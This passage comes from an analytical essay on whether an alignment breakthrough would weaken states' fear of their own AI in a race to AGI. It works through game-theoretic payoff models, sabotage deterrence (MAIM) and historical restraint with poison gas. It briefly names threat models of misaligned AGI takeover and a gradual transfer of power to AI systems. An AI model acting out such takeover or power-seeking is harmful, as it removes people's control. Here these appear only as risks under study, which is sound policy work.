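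Restraint may even shorten itself, because it gives safety researchers more time and so makes an alignment breakthrough more likely, which would weaken one of the reasons for holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if a race doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

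### Dangers that alignment leaves in place

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a coordination game, but they start with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept and revise them in three steps.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing brings catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
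| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Deterrence and cooperation can reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The catastrophic risks make a mutual race worse, but a country still wants to race alone. The game becomes a coordination game only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of winning and raise the value of cooperating. With their numbers, it would remain a coordination game even if a breakthrough raised the payoff of a mutual race from 1 back to 2.

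This probably makes restraint look stronger than it is. A country racing alone could also lose control of its AI, but the second step does not lower its payoff. The RAND model subtracts c in both cases. The final increase from 3 to 5 also depends partly on risks that cooperation would reduce, so a breakthrough might shrink that gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves warn that only the order of the payoffs should carry much weight.

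Their stronger argument is that alignment would deal with only one of the five catastrophic risks they list, a takeover by misaligned AGI. The other four are:

- misuse of an aligned AGI by whoever controls it
- a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI
- a series of disruptions that builds up until society collapses
- a gradual transfer of power from people to AI systems that each do what their users want

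They add that these risks may be linked, because learning that a takeover is unrealistic could make misuse more likely. In the RAND illustration, the game would still be a coordination game if the cost of misuse and war rose from 10 to more than 16.

But a government might fear these dangers less than losing control, because misuse by the owner of an aligned AGI mostly threatens other people. Katzke and Futerman argue that even a well-controlled superintelligence would endanger American democracy, because the few people in charge of it could overpower everyone else in the country. That is a serious danger to citizens, but a president who expected to be one of those few people might not see it as a drawback at all.

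Katzke and Futerman expect that rivals might start a preventive war by attacking a superintelligence project before it is finished. Fear of such an attack, like fear of the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, is not self-deterrence, because it depends on what an adversary does. Of the remaining dangers, social collapse and the gradual loss of power to AI come closest to causing self-deterrence, since they would eventually hurt the leader too. But both might seem too slow or uncertain to stop a government that believed it was about to win.

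### When the rival is already racing

The weakest point of the shared-fear view is in the RAND model itself. In the illustration, a country whose rival is accelerating gains 16 by accelerating too, both before and after the breakthrough. The size of c makes no difference because both countries will bear it anyway. Fear of losing control therefore restrains only a country that believes its rival is probably holding back, so a breakthrough removes no restraint from a country that doesn't believe this.

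Katzke and Futerman give an example of how this could happen. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. China would then either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage, and the United States regards both outcomes as equally bad. A government concerned only with survival will go ahead, since 10 percent is less than 20.

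By the same arithmetic, the United States would hold back if it put China's chance of building the system below 10 percent. If a breakthrough cut the chance of losing control to 1 percent, that threshold would also fall to 1 percent, and few governments could ever be that sure that a rival would not build the system.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that most of the risks are already present once an adversary is racing. They take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race, but they argue that no such opponent exists and that a country makes its rival less likely to race by holding back. In 2025, they did not think a race to AGI had begun. They noted that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers were releasing many leading models for anyone to download.

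Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They also describe a widespread belief in the United States that the race has already begun. In a coordination game, that belief could start a race even if it were false.

The RAND model may exaggerate this weakness, because it counts the harm c against both countries even when the careful one finishes first. Suppose instead that they suffer c only if a country that accelerated wins. Against a racing rival, the careful country still has a 30 percent chance of winning and so preventing the harm. With c at 30, holding back reduces its expected harm by 9 points but loses it 16 points through worse odds of winning, so it still accelerates. If c were above about 53, it would hold back even against a racing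 rival.

A government that feared human extinction might well put c far above that level. That fear could then be a powerful restraint, which a breakthrough would remove, but only if the government's own caution lowered the chance of catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, however, that in the AGI race, unlike in a nuclear standoff, a country does not change the likelihood of catastrophe by waiting.

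## The view that a shared catastrophe does not restrain a race

If waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely, fear of it gives a state no reason to wait. *The Suicide Region*, by the finance scholar David Tan (2025, revised May 2026), builds a model of the race to AGI around this idea. Under standard investment theory, an investor should usually wait and learn more when a decision is irreversible and its outcome very uncertain. Even in a winner-takes-all patent race, enough uncertainty can lead all competitors to hold off. Yet the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that misaligned AGI could cause a global catastrophe.

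Tan argues that the catastrophe would hurt a state just as badly if its rival caused it, so the danger does not affect the choice between going first and going second. If he is right, an alignment breakthrough would remove a fear that had not been restraining anyone.

### Tan's model

Two states compete to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. V is the value of the AGI, which changes unpredictably over time, and I is the cost of deploying it. With probability π the AGI is aligned. Otherwise it causes a global catastrophe that costs each state D. S is the share of V that goes to the state that comes second. The expected payoffs are

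First mover: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second mover: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected harm from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. Subtracting the second payoff from the first therefore removes it and leaves

(1 − 2S)πV − I

A state prefers to go first when this is greater than zero, which happens once V passes the preemption threshold:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D does not appear, so a catastrophe a thousand times worse would leave this threshold where it was.

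Tan compares it with a survival threshold, the value at which the first mover breaks even after counting the expected harm:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

This threshold does rise with D. The "suicide region" lies between the two thresholds. In it, a state deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding, but states will take such a risk when they share the danger and only the winner gets the prize.

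Tan expects S to be close to zero, because the first state with AGI would dominate the other in every field. The width of the suicide region, the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, is then (1 − π)D / π, so the region exists whenever there is any danger. Tan's two thresholds are correct, but his statement that the region requires D to be greater than ((1 − 2S)πV − I) / (1 − π) appears to be a slip. With S at zero, that condition determines whether a particular V is below the survival threshold, not whether the region exists.

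### A breakthrough and a shield in the same formulas

Tan also applies his method to a nuclear standoff. There, π is the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's weapons before they can retaliate, D is the harm from retaliation, and V is the gain from winning. A state that waits survives, so Tan sets the payoff from waiting at about zero. The state should attack only if V is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

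This is the same as the survival threshold when S is zero. Here D does restrain a state, because the state can avoid the harm by not attacking.

A missile shield and an alignment breakthrough can both be treated as increases in π, though Tan does not ask what either would do to these thresholds. A shield raises the chance that an attacker escapes retaliation, and a breakthrough raises the chance that an AGI is aligned. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment depends on time spent on safety research through the formula π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time and λ is the speed of learning. Raising π from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 3.3 times as much research time, or a breakthrough that makes the research about 3.3 times as productive.

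In the following illustration, I is 10, D is 100 and S is 0, and both states share the breakthrough.

| Illustration | π = 0.5 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI race: preemption threshold | 20 | 11 |
| AGI race: survival threshold | 120 | 22 |
| AGI race: width of the suicide region | 100 | 11 |
| Nuclear standoff: threshold for attacking | 120 | 22 |

The breakthrough lowers the preemption threshold by only 9 points, because an AGI that is more likely to work is worth deploying at a lower V. Reduced fear contributes none of this drop. The shield lowers the nuclear threshold by 98 points, about 9 from the better odds of winning and the other 89 from the reduced fear of retaliation.

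Suppose that V is 50 in both cases.

| Illustration with V = 50 | Payoff from acting | Payoff from waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI race before the breakthrough | −35 | −50 | Deploy |
| AGI race after the breakthrough | 25 | −10 | Deploy |
| Nuclear standoff before the shield | −35 | 0 | Hold back |
| Nuclear standoff after the shield | 25 | 0 | Attack |

The payoffs from acting are identical, and the only difference is what happens to a state that waits. The shield leads a state that was holding back to attack. The breakthrough changes no decision and leaves both states better off, the first mover by 60 points and the second by 40.

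Tan also works out when a planner deciding for both states would deploy. The planner counts D twice, once for each state, so the threshold is 220 before the breakthrough and 33 after it. At a V of 50, the race leaves the two states a combined 85 points worse off before the breakthrough and 15 points better off afterward. A small exception to this improvement is an AGI worth between 11 and 20, which a state would leave unused before the breakthrough but deploy at a loss afterward.

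### When only one state has the breakthrough

Tan considers what happens when a state believes that its own safety methods are better than its rival's. If it lets the rival go first, it loses the prize and also faces a greater risk of catastrophe. This gives it an extra reason to deploy, which Tan calls the "saviour premium":

D × (π of its own AGI − π of the rival's AGI)

With S at zero, its preemption threshold becomes

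(I − saviour premium) / π of its own AGI

Suppose the leader has a breakthrough that raises its π to 0.9 while the rival's stays at 0.5. The premium is 40 and the leader's threshold is −33. The leader would give up 10 to deploy an AGI with no value, just to keep the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. The danger again affects the leader's decision, but now it favors deploying. If D doubled to 200, the threshold would fall to −78.

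This affects Tan's view of "warning shots", limited AI disasters, such as a market crash caused by a trading system, that might frighten governments into cooperating. He argues that a warning shot that raises both states' estimates of D leaves the preemption threshold unchanged if they have the same π, but speeds up the race if each thinks its own methods are safer.

The premium depends on what each state believes, and both can believe they are the safer one. Tan sees this attitude in the leaders of AI companies, citing Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards and Elon Musk's presentation of xAI as a corrective to its competitors. If each of two states estimates its own π at 0.9 and the other's at 0.5, both thresholds are −33, and at least one of the states is wrong.

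The result changes if the rival accepts that the leader's AGI is safer, a case Tan does not discuss. Under the same formula, the rival's threshold rises from 20 to 100, because going first would mean a 50 percent chance of catastrophe from its own AGI instead of a 10 percent chance from the leader's. At a V of 50, the rival gets −35 from deploying and −10 from letting the leader go first, so it should stand aside. A breakthrough that the leader could prove to others might therefore end the race.

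That result is fragile because Tan's second mover loses nothing when the first mover succeeds. Tan writes that the winner would effectively end the loser's sovereignty, but with S at zero the loser's payoff is zero, the same as if nobody had built AGI. If the second mover counted domination by the first as a loss of more than about 28 points, it would deploy its own dangerous AGI after all. A government could easily consider losing its independence much worse than that.

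### Whether the rival will deploy anyway

D cancels because Tan assumes that if one state does not deploy AGI, the other will. Let r be the probability that the rival deploys if the state holds back. Tan's race sets r at 1. For any other value, with S at zero and the same π for both states, the state should deploy when V is greater than

(I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D) / π

This is Tan's preemption threshold when r is 1 and his survival threshold when r is 0. The table uses the same figures as before.

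| Chance that the rival deploys if the state holds back | Threshold before the breakthrough | Threshold after the breakthrough | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 90 percent | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 50 percent | 70 | 17 | 53 |
| 0 percent | 120 | 22 | 98 |

The cancellation is complete only in the first row. Even a 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back doubles the effect of the breakthrough. In the last row, the breakthrough reduces the state's restraint as much as the shield does in the nuclear standoff.

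This assumption also separates Tan's model from the RAND model described earlier, in which fear of a shared catastrophe can keep both countries at a careful pace. In the RAND model too, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of a country's decision if its rival accelerates. But Abraham and colleagues also consider a rival that stays at the careful pace, and then the harm does affect the decision. Tan's model leaves out this possibility because one of the two states always deploys. The size of the danger cannot settle the disagreement, because a larger catastrophe does not restrain a country in the RAND model if its rival is accelerating, and even a moderate one restrains a state in Tan's model if r is low enough.

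*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a game much like Tan's, except that both sides can decide not to build. The game becomes a coordination game once the danger is great enough that a side building alone would expect to lose more than it gained. Apart from the cost of investment, this is the same as being below Tan's survival threshold. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 percent chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect this condition, but it does affect how much trust the two sides need.

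By this reasoning, Tan's whole suicide region is a coordination game. Inside it, each state would rather go first than second, but would also rather that nobody deployed. A state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than

(πV − I) / ((1 − π)D)

With V at 50, the required confidence rises from 30 percent when π is 0.5 to 83 percent when π is 0.7. Once π passes about 0.73, no level of confidence is enough. A gradual improvement in alignment could therefore end an agreement between two states that trusted each other, as it can in the RAND model.

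The end of such an agreement would sometimes benefit both states. If V is 50 after the breakthrough and each state has an even chance of going first, each expects to gain 7.5 points from racing, compared with nothing from mutual restraint. If V is between 22 and 33, both lose by racing, but each would do worse by stopping alone. If each state counts domination by the other as a loss of more than about 17 points, both also lose by racing when V is 50.

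### How reasonable the assumption is

Tan's contrast with nuclear weapons depends on assuming that the rival in the AGI race will act if the state waits, but that the nuclear rival will not. A government in a severe crisis might not make the second assumption. Suppose such a government were certain that the enemy was about to attack, and that it would lose the full 100 points if struck first. Attacking first would then be better at any V above −80, and a greater D would make the government more eager to attack. This is the fear of going second that Kent wanted to include in calculations of nuclear stability. The LessWrong post likewise describes a nuclear first strike as a coordination game when striking first can weaken the enemy's retaliation but not prevent it.

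Still, there are reasons to think that a rival is more likely to deploy AGI than to start a nuclear war. Building an AGI is not an attack, companies have commercial reasons to do it, and the last steps may be hard for outsiders to see. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will deploy. If three rivals each had an independent 50 percent chance of deploying, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 88 percent. Tan notes that D still cancels with more than two players, but this again assumes that somebody will deploy.

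Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Below a critical market size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they expect to lose and race anyway. Tan's model is therefore not the only one in which racers expect to lose, though their racers are firms and their result depends on market structure.

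The assumption is weakest when one state is far ahead, because a rival that is years from having AGI cannot deploy it soon. Tan accepts this. He writes that if reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, the leading state could ignore the preemption threshold and wait until deployment was worth the risk. Fear of its own AI would then restrain it, and an alignment breakthrough would remove that restraint from the kind of state most likely to make the breakthrough.

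But monitoring could make the end of the race more dangerous. A state that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out its own unsafe system to avoid defeat. Tan therefore expects good monitoring to bring calm during most of the race and a rush at the end, unless the states also agree to share the prize.

If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a state's racing encourages its opponents to race, the state also partly controls r. A state that treats r as fixed at 100 percent may help raise it to that level.

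Governments may be accelerating because they think AGI is worth the risk, with no suicide region involved, so the behavior Tan set out to explain does not show who is right. Tan reports that Amodei and Musk have put the chance of catastrophic failure at about 20 percent, and that the median AI researcher in a large survey gave a 5 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. With the illustrative values of I and D, a 5 percent risk puts the preemption threshold at 11 and the survival threshold at 16. Any AGI worth more than 16 would be worth deploying even if no rival existed. The gap between the two thresholds would be much wider for a government that set D far above 100, as one that took extinction seriously probably would.

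### Unequal harm and sabotage

The cancellation also requires that a catastrophe hurt a state equally no matter whose AI caused it. It fails only if a state would suffer more from its own AI than from its rival's. The two states can have different losses, because each compares only its own two payoffs. If one would lose 100 and the other 300, each can still cancel its own loss. Tan's assumption that D is the same for both states is therefore less of a limitation than he suggests.

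Human extinction would be the same loss for a state whichever country's AI caused it. A smaller disaster, such as an AI shutting down the power grid it was connected to, would probably do the most damage in the country that built the AI. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its own AI failed and 60 if its rival's did. Its preemption threshold before the breakthrough would be 60 instead of 20, and a shared breakthrough would lower it to about 16. Fear of this kind of accident can restrain a state even if its rival is certain to deploy. Tan's proposal to penalize the first mover for an unsafe deployment works the same way, by adding a loss that the second mover does not share.

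The model also allows for only one AGI, because the game ends with the first deployment. In a comment, the LessWrong post's author considers what would change if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe. Holding back would then make everyone safer even if the rival went ahead. If each of two AGIs had an independent 50 percent chance of being misaligned, deploying both would carry a 75 percent risk of at least one catastrophe, compared with 50 percent for one alone. The danger would again be a reason not to deploy, and at high levels of risk mutual restraint could become the only stable outcome. Whether this applies depends on how completely the first AGI could stop the second.

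Tan leaves out sabotage. In his race, neither state can stop the other's project, so each can avoid coming second only by going first. If a state could instead stop its rival's deployment 80 percent of the time, r would fall from 100 to 20 percent even if the rival was certain to try, and the state's threshold would rise from 20 to 100. The ability to sabotage its rival would let the state act on its fear of its own AI, because it could wait without guaranteeing that the rival would win. A shared breakthrough would then lower the threshold from 100 to 20, a much larger effect than in Tan's race.

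This calculation omits the cost of sabotage and the chance of retaliation. It also includes sabotage by only one side, although the rival could sabotage the state's project too, as in Root's model. A state considering AGI would then also have to weigh the possibility that its rival might sabotage the project before it is finished.

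## The view that rivals' threats of sabotage outlast the breakthrough

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which a state gives up any bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to disable the project through sabotage before it succeeds. They predict this standoff because they think states already have the means and motive to sabotage each other's AI projects, and they want governments to make it a stable regime with clearer limits and inspections.

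### A rival in danger either way

If the leader lost control of a superintelligence, the AI might destroy the rival along with everyone else. If the leader kept control, it could use the AI to dominate the rival. Either outcome would threaten the rival's survival, giving it a reason to stop the project whether or not the AI is aligned.

Applying this to an alignment breakthrough requires an inference. A breakthrough makes the leader less likely to lose control of its AI and more likely to have a superintelligence it can use. The rival no longer has to fear a runaway AI, but it still has to fear the leader. If it does not believe in the breakthrough, it will fear both.

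Wildeford and Delaney criticized MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and a defender of the proposal answered in the comments that states have a reason to sabotage a rival if it is far ahead in AI or seems likely to lose control. A breakthrough would deal with the danger of losing control, but it would not close the gap between rivals and might widen it, since a leader that trusts its AI can let it do more of the research.

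Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most plausible path to such a gap is fully automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They think this would alarm even the leader's allies, because it could also end in loss of control. An ally that believed the alignment breakthrough was real might stop objecting, because a friendly government's superintelligence is less frightening than one that nobody controls. The leader would then have fewer opponents, but they would be the ones with the most to fear from its power.

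### Denial, with punishment mixed in

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the threatened actions as an escalation ladder, so that a state can start with the milder steps and give its rival a chance to stop. The steps run from covert interference and cyberattacks to physical attacks on AI facilities, and then to wider hostilities.

Most of this is deterrence by denial, since the rival has to act before the AI is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja stress this difference from nuclear retaliation and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Because the rival acts first, it does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. It also does not need to admit what it did, since the risk of sabotage can deter a state that will never learn who was responsible.

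In an essay that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr identified a weakness in a pure threat of denial. A state loses its project whether it halts the work or rivals sabotage it, so it might as well try. Suppose, using invented figures, that a superintelligence is worth 1,000 to the leader, that an attempt costs 10, and that a breakthrough has removed the danger of losing control. The attempt is then worthwhile at any chance of success above 1 percent, so sabotage would have to work almost every time to deter the leader.

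*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches a similar conclusion. MIRI thinks that sabotage would probably only delay a project, and that a delay would matter little to a state that hopes to dominate the world. To deter such a state, rivals would have to threaten more than its AI project, which makes this deterrence by punishment. The top of the escalation ladder already involves such a threat, because wider hostilities would damage things unrelated to AI. MIRI considers this reliance on punishment a serious problem, since threats of punishment tend to be less stable than credible threats of denial and more likely to escalate.

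An alignment breakthrough and a missile shield could also reinforce each other. A shield does little against covert interference, but if the rival has to back up its sabotage by threatening missile attacks on other targets, a shield would weaken that part of MAIM. A leader with both would have less to fear from its own AI and from a rival determined to stop it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. Rivals could also reserve their most severe threats for especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and so push the state toward safer ones. The argument about spending would still hold after a breakthrough, but the argument about safer methods would be somewhat weaker, because a leader that no longer considered a recursion dangerous would give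 up more by avoiding it.

### Knowing when to act

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and three of them concern the red line, the limit that a state must not cross. A state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and the other side must be able to monitor the line and explain clearly where it is. MIRI considers the lack of such a line the main problem with MAIM.

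Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that AI systems take over research gradually. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, even if nobody designed it for that. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model can do, and they often improve a model considerably after training it. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could move forward in steps too small to justify an attack, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable.

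Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that it is probably harder to deter a state from developing a superintelligence than from using AI in a particular way, because nobody has a reliable sign that development has reached a tipping point. If she is right, a rival whose sabotage failed might still use its nuclear weapons to deter the worst uses of the finished system. But this deterrence would again depend on fear of retaliation, and it would last only as long as the superintelligence could not find the rival's submarines or design a working missile shield.

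In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that there would be time to intervene, because most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise limits. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

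This example is less helpful than it looks, because a country knows when its power grid has failed and can investigate before it retaliates, whereas a saboteur who waits for proof may be too late. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* offers a closer parallel. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty makes it more careful. This parallel is still imperfect, because NATO can see the aircraft.

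Much AI progress is harder to see. Wildeford and Delaney warn that a state might hide its data centers or spread the work over many sites, and that even an open project can be hard for outsiders to assess. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that this difficulty is greater than the MAIM paper acknowledges. MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this by threatening targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but that again leads to punishment.

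In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr treats the same uncertainty as a reason to reject the whole approach. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be good enough to justify starting a war. In their earlier essay, he and his RAND colleagues predicted constant suspicion and a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defense against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage would restrain anyone. Delaney is more optimistic about visibility, at least for China, because he doubts that American AI projects can keep Chinese spies out. The breakthrough itself might be harder to detect than a data center, since it consists partly of the leader's confidence in its own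 system. A rival could keep relying on the leader's caution after it had ended.

### Whether sabotage would work

Even a rival that knew when to act might not be able to do enough damage. MIRI points out that developers can resume training from a saved version of a model. It also notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that the MIRI author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but this slowed AI development without stopping it. Such exercises are weak evidence, and the author acknowledges that the sample is small. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

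Hendrycks and Khoja think that AI projects are much more exposed than this. The largest data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and security at most AI companies is lax. A state could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money, and the state might fall behind in the meantime.

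The two sides also disagree about whether a state should try to protect its AI projects from attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want the projects to remain vulnerable, and point to the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defenses. Mazarr recommends dispersing and defending AI facilities so that nobody is tempted to attack them. In another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient.

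Both positions have a precedent in missile defense, where interceptors around silos discourage a first strike but interceptors around cities may encourage one. Protecting a data center could have either effect. It mostly reduces the temptation to attack if the data center runs hospitals and banks, but if the data center is about to produce a superintelligence, protecting it takes away the rival's last chance to avoid being dominated.

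The closest AI counterpart to a missile shield is therefore a data center that a rival cannot disable. An alignment breakthrough does not protect the data center, but it gives the leader more reason to pay for protection, because the finished AI is more likely to be useful. The threat of sabotage would outlast the breakthrough, but perhaps only until the leader finished building its defenses.

### Fear of escalation

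A rival might also decide that sabotage is too dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage this choice by threatening massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects.

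In that case, fear of retaliation would restrain the rival and protect the leader's project. A missile shield would make the leader's promise more believable, because the leader would have less to fear from the war that might follow. This is another way a shield would weaken MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. They admit that few people see it that way now, but they expect attitudes to change, as happened with nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. An alignment breakthrough might slow this change. A state could no longer claim that its sabotage protects everyone from an uncontrolled AI. It would mainly be protecting itself, which other governments might find harder to excuse.

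Some kinds of sabotage raise more fear of escalation than others. Delaney observes that states already tolerate a good deal of hacking but regard missile strikes on civilian AI projects as far outside the rules. The sabotage a rival is most willing to carry out probably also does the least lasting damage. Lonergan is more open to the possibility that the threat could work. She thinks a state might influence its rival by credibly threatening what AI development depends on, such as energy, data centers and advanced chips.

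### Delaney's estimates

Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the previous ones are true. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the rival.

- China expects to become almost powerless if the United States alone develops superintelligence: about 70 percent.
- China then carries out sabotage that delays American AI development by at least six months: about 60 percent.
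- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war: about 60 percent.

Together these give a chance of about 25 percent, which Delaney gives as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. But by his definitions, such a delay requires only the two claims about China, which have a combined chance of 42 percent. The 25 percent figure also requires the United States to give way. These numbers are all one analyst's judgment, and raising each estimate by 10 points would raise the combined chance of all three to about 39 percent.

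Delaney does not estimate the effect of an alignment breakthrough, but his reasons for each claim suggest what it might be.

China's expectations might change little. One of Delaney's reasons for the first estimate is that a misaligned superintelligence could take power from both countries, and a breakthrough that China believed in would remove that reason. He also expects that automated research could turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage, a danger that grows if the AI follows American orders. His main reason for doubt is that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, a difficulty unrelated to alignment. Mazarr's account would support a lower estimate both before and after a breakthrough. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that gives one country absolute power, and he reports that most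 Chinese experts do not see such a moment approaching.

An alignment breakthrough could make China either more or less willing to act. China would still have no reason to trust American promises to respect its sovereignty. But Delaney mentions that the United States could give its AI systems a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments or letting anyone build a new AI without the same rule. A breakthrough would make that commitment more meaningful because the AI could be relied on to follow the rule. China would still have to verify that the rule was there, and the United States might not want to limit itself in this way.

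Speed could instead push China toward sabotage. Delaney thinks China might hold off if it expected to catch up quickly or steal the leading models. A leader that no longer had to slow down for safety might pull too far ahead for China to count on either. China would then have less time to decide and more reason to act early. If it stole the alignment method as well as the models, it could join the race with less fear of its own AI.

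A breakthrough would most clearly affect whether the United States would back down. Delaney worries that American hawks would reject any concession that looked like submission to China, but he notes that the government could avoid this impression by saying it was holding back because of "its own safety worries". After a breakthrough, that explanation would no longer be believable. A president who had announced that American AI was safe, and then stopped its development after a Chinese attack, would plainly be giving in.

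The safety explanation might also be true, which would make its loss matter even more. While alignment is unsolved, a pause gives the United States time to work on it, so backing down has a benefit besides avoiding war. Delaney counts this extra time as one of the main advantages of a slowdown. Once alignment is solved, the United States would mostly be giving up a chance at dominance to avoid a war. Avoiding a nuclear war is still an excellent reason to compromise, but compromising is easier with a second good reason.

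A government that wanted to compromise could keep its breakthrough secret or emphasize the remaining doubts. It could also cite other dangers, such as terrorists misusing AI. Losing the safety explanation would therefore make backing down harder, but not impossible. If the chance of the United States backing down fell from 60 to 40 percent and Delaney's other estimates stayed the same, the total would fall from about 25 to 17 percent. It would fall further if China saw that the United States was less likely to yield and decided that sabotage was not worth the risk.

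### If the threat of sabotage is weak

On Delaney's figures, MAIM probably would not make the United States give way. If the United States still held back from building a superintelligence, the main reason would have to be something else. It might be cost, public opposition or a belief that superintelligence was still far off, but fear of losing control is an obvious candidate. If that fear were the main reason, self-deterrence would be doing more to restrain the United States than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose. They partly allow for this, writing that without coordination, a state's decision to start an intelligence recursion would depend on how likely it thought it was to lose control.

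While that fear lasts, it can make a weak threat of sabotage look strong. In the first section's invented example, the leader had an expected gain of 50 and an expected loss of 210 before a breakthrough and 20 after it. Suppose sabotage lowers the gain to 30 by cutting the chance of success from 50 to 30 percent. Before the breakthrough, the leader holds back, and the rival may conclude that its threats are working, although the leader would have held back without them. After the breakthrough, the leader goes ahead despite the sabotage. To stop the leader, the rival would have to push the chance of success below 20 percent.

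Neither side could easily find out in advance whether the threat of sabotage was enough to deter it, because that threat would first be properly tested only after fear of its own AI had gone. In its 2025 essay, MIRI asked why states were not already going beyond export controls and using threats or sabotage to stop each other's AI progress. If any state was holding back then, it was probably not because a rival had openly threatened it.

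## Whether fear of one's own weapons has held states and laboratories back

A government that holds back usually has several reasons, and the records seldom show which one was decisive. If self-deterrence is strong, a state should hold back even when its enemy cannot retaliate, and it should become bolder once it finds some protection against the consequences it feared. Cases that test either prediction are more useful than others.

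### Poison gas

Michaels traces the reluctance to use chemical weapons to an old norm against poison, which the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 wrote into law. Armies still used gas on the battlefields of the First World War, but governments on both sides rejected calls to use it on enemy cities. They feared retaliation in kind, and they feared that gassing civilians would turn neutral countries against them and perhaps bring those countries into the war. Both fears led to the same decision, so it is hard to tell how much either contributed.

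The early years of the Second World War help to separate fear of one's own weapons from fear of retaliation. Germany attacked Poland in 1939, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands in 1940, and Greece and Yugoslavia in 1941, and did not use poison gas in any of these campaigns. The countries it attacked had almost no prospect of retaliating with gas, and Britain had not threatened to do so on their behalf. Winston Churchill made the first such threat in May 1942, when he announced that Britain would use gas against military targets all over Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union.

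Michaels gives three plausible explanations for the earlier restraint:

- Gas offered no military advantage.
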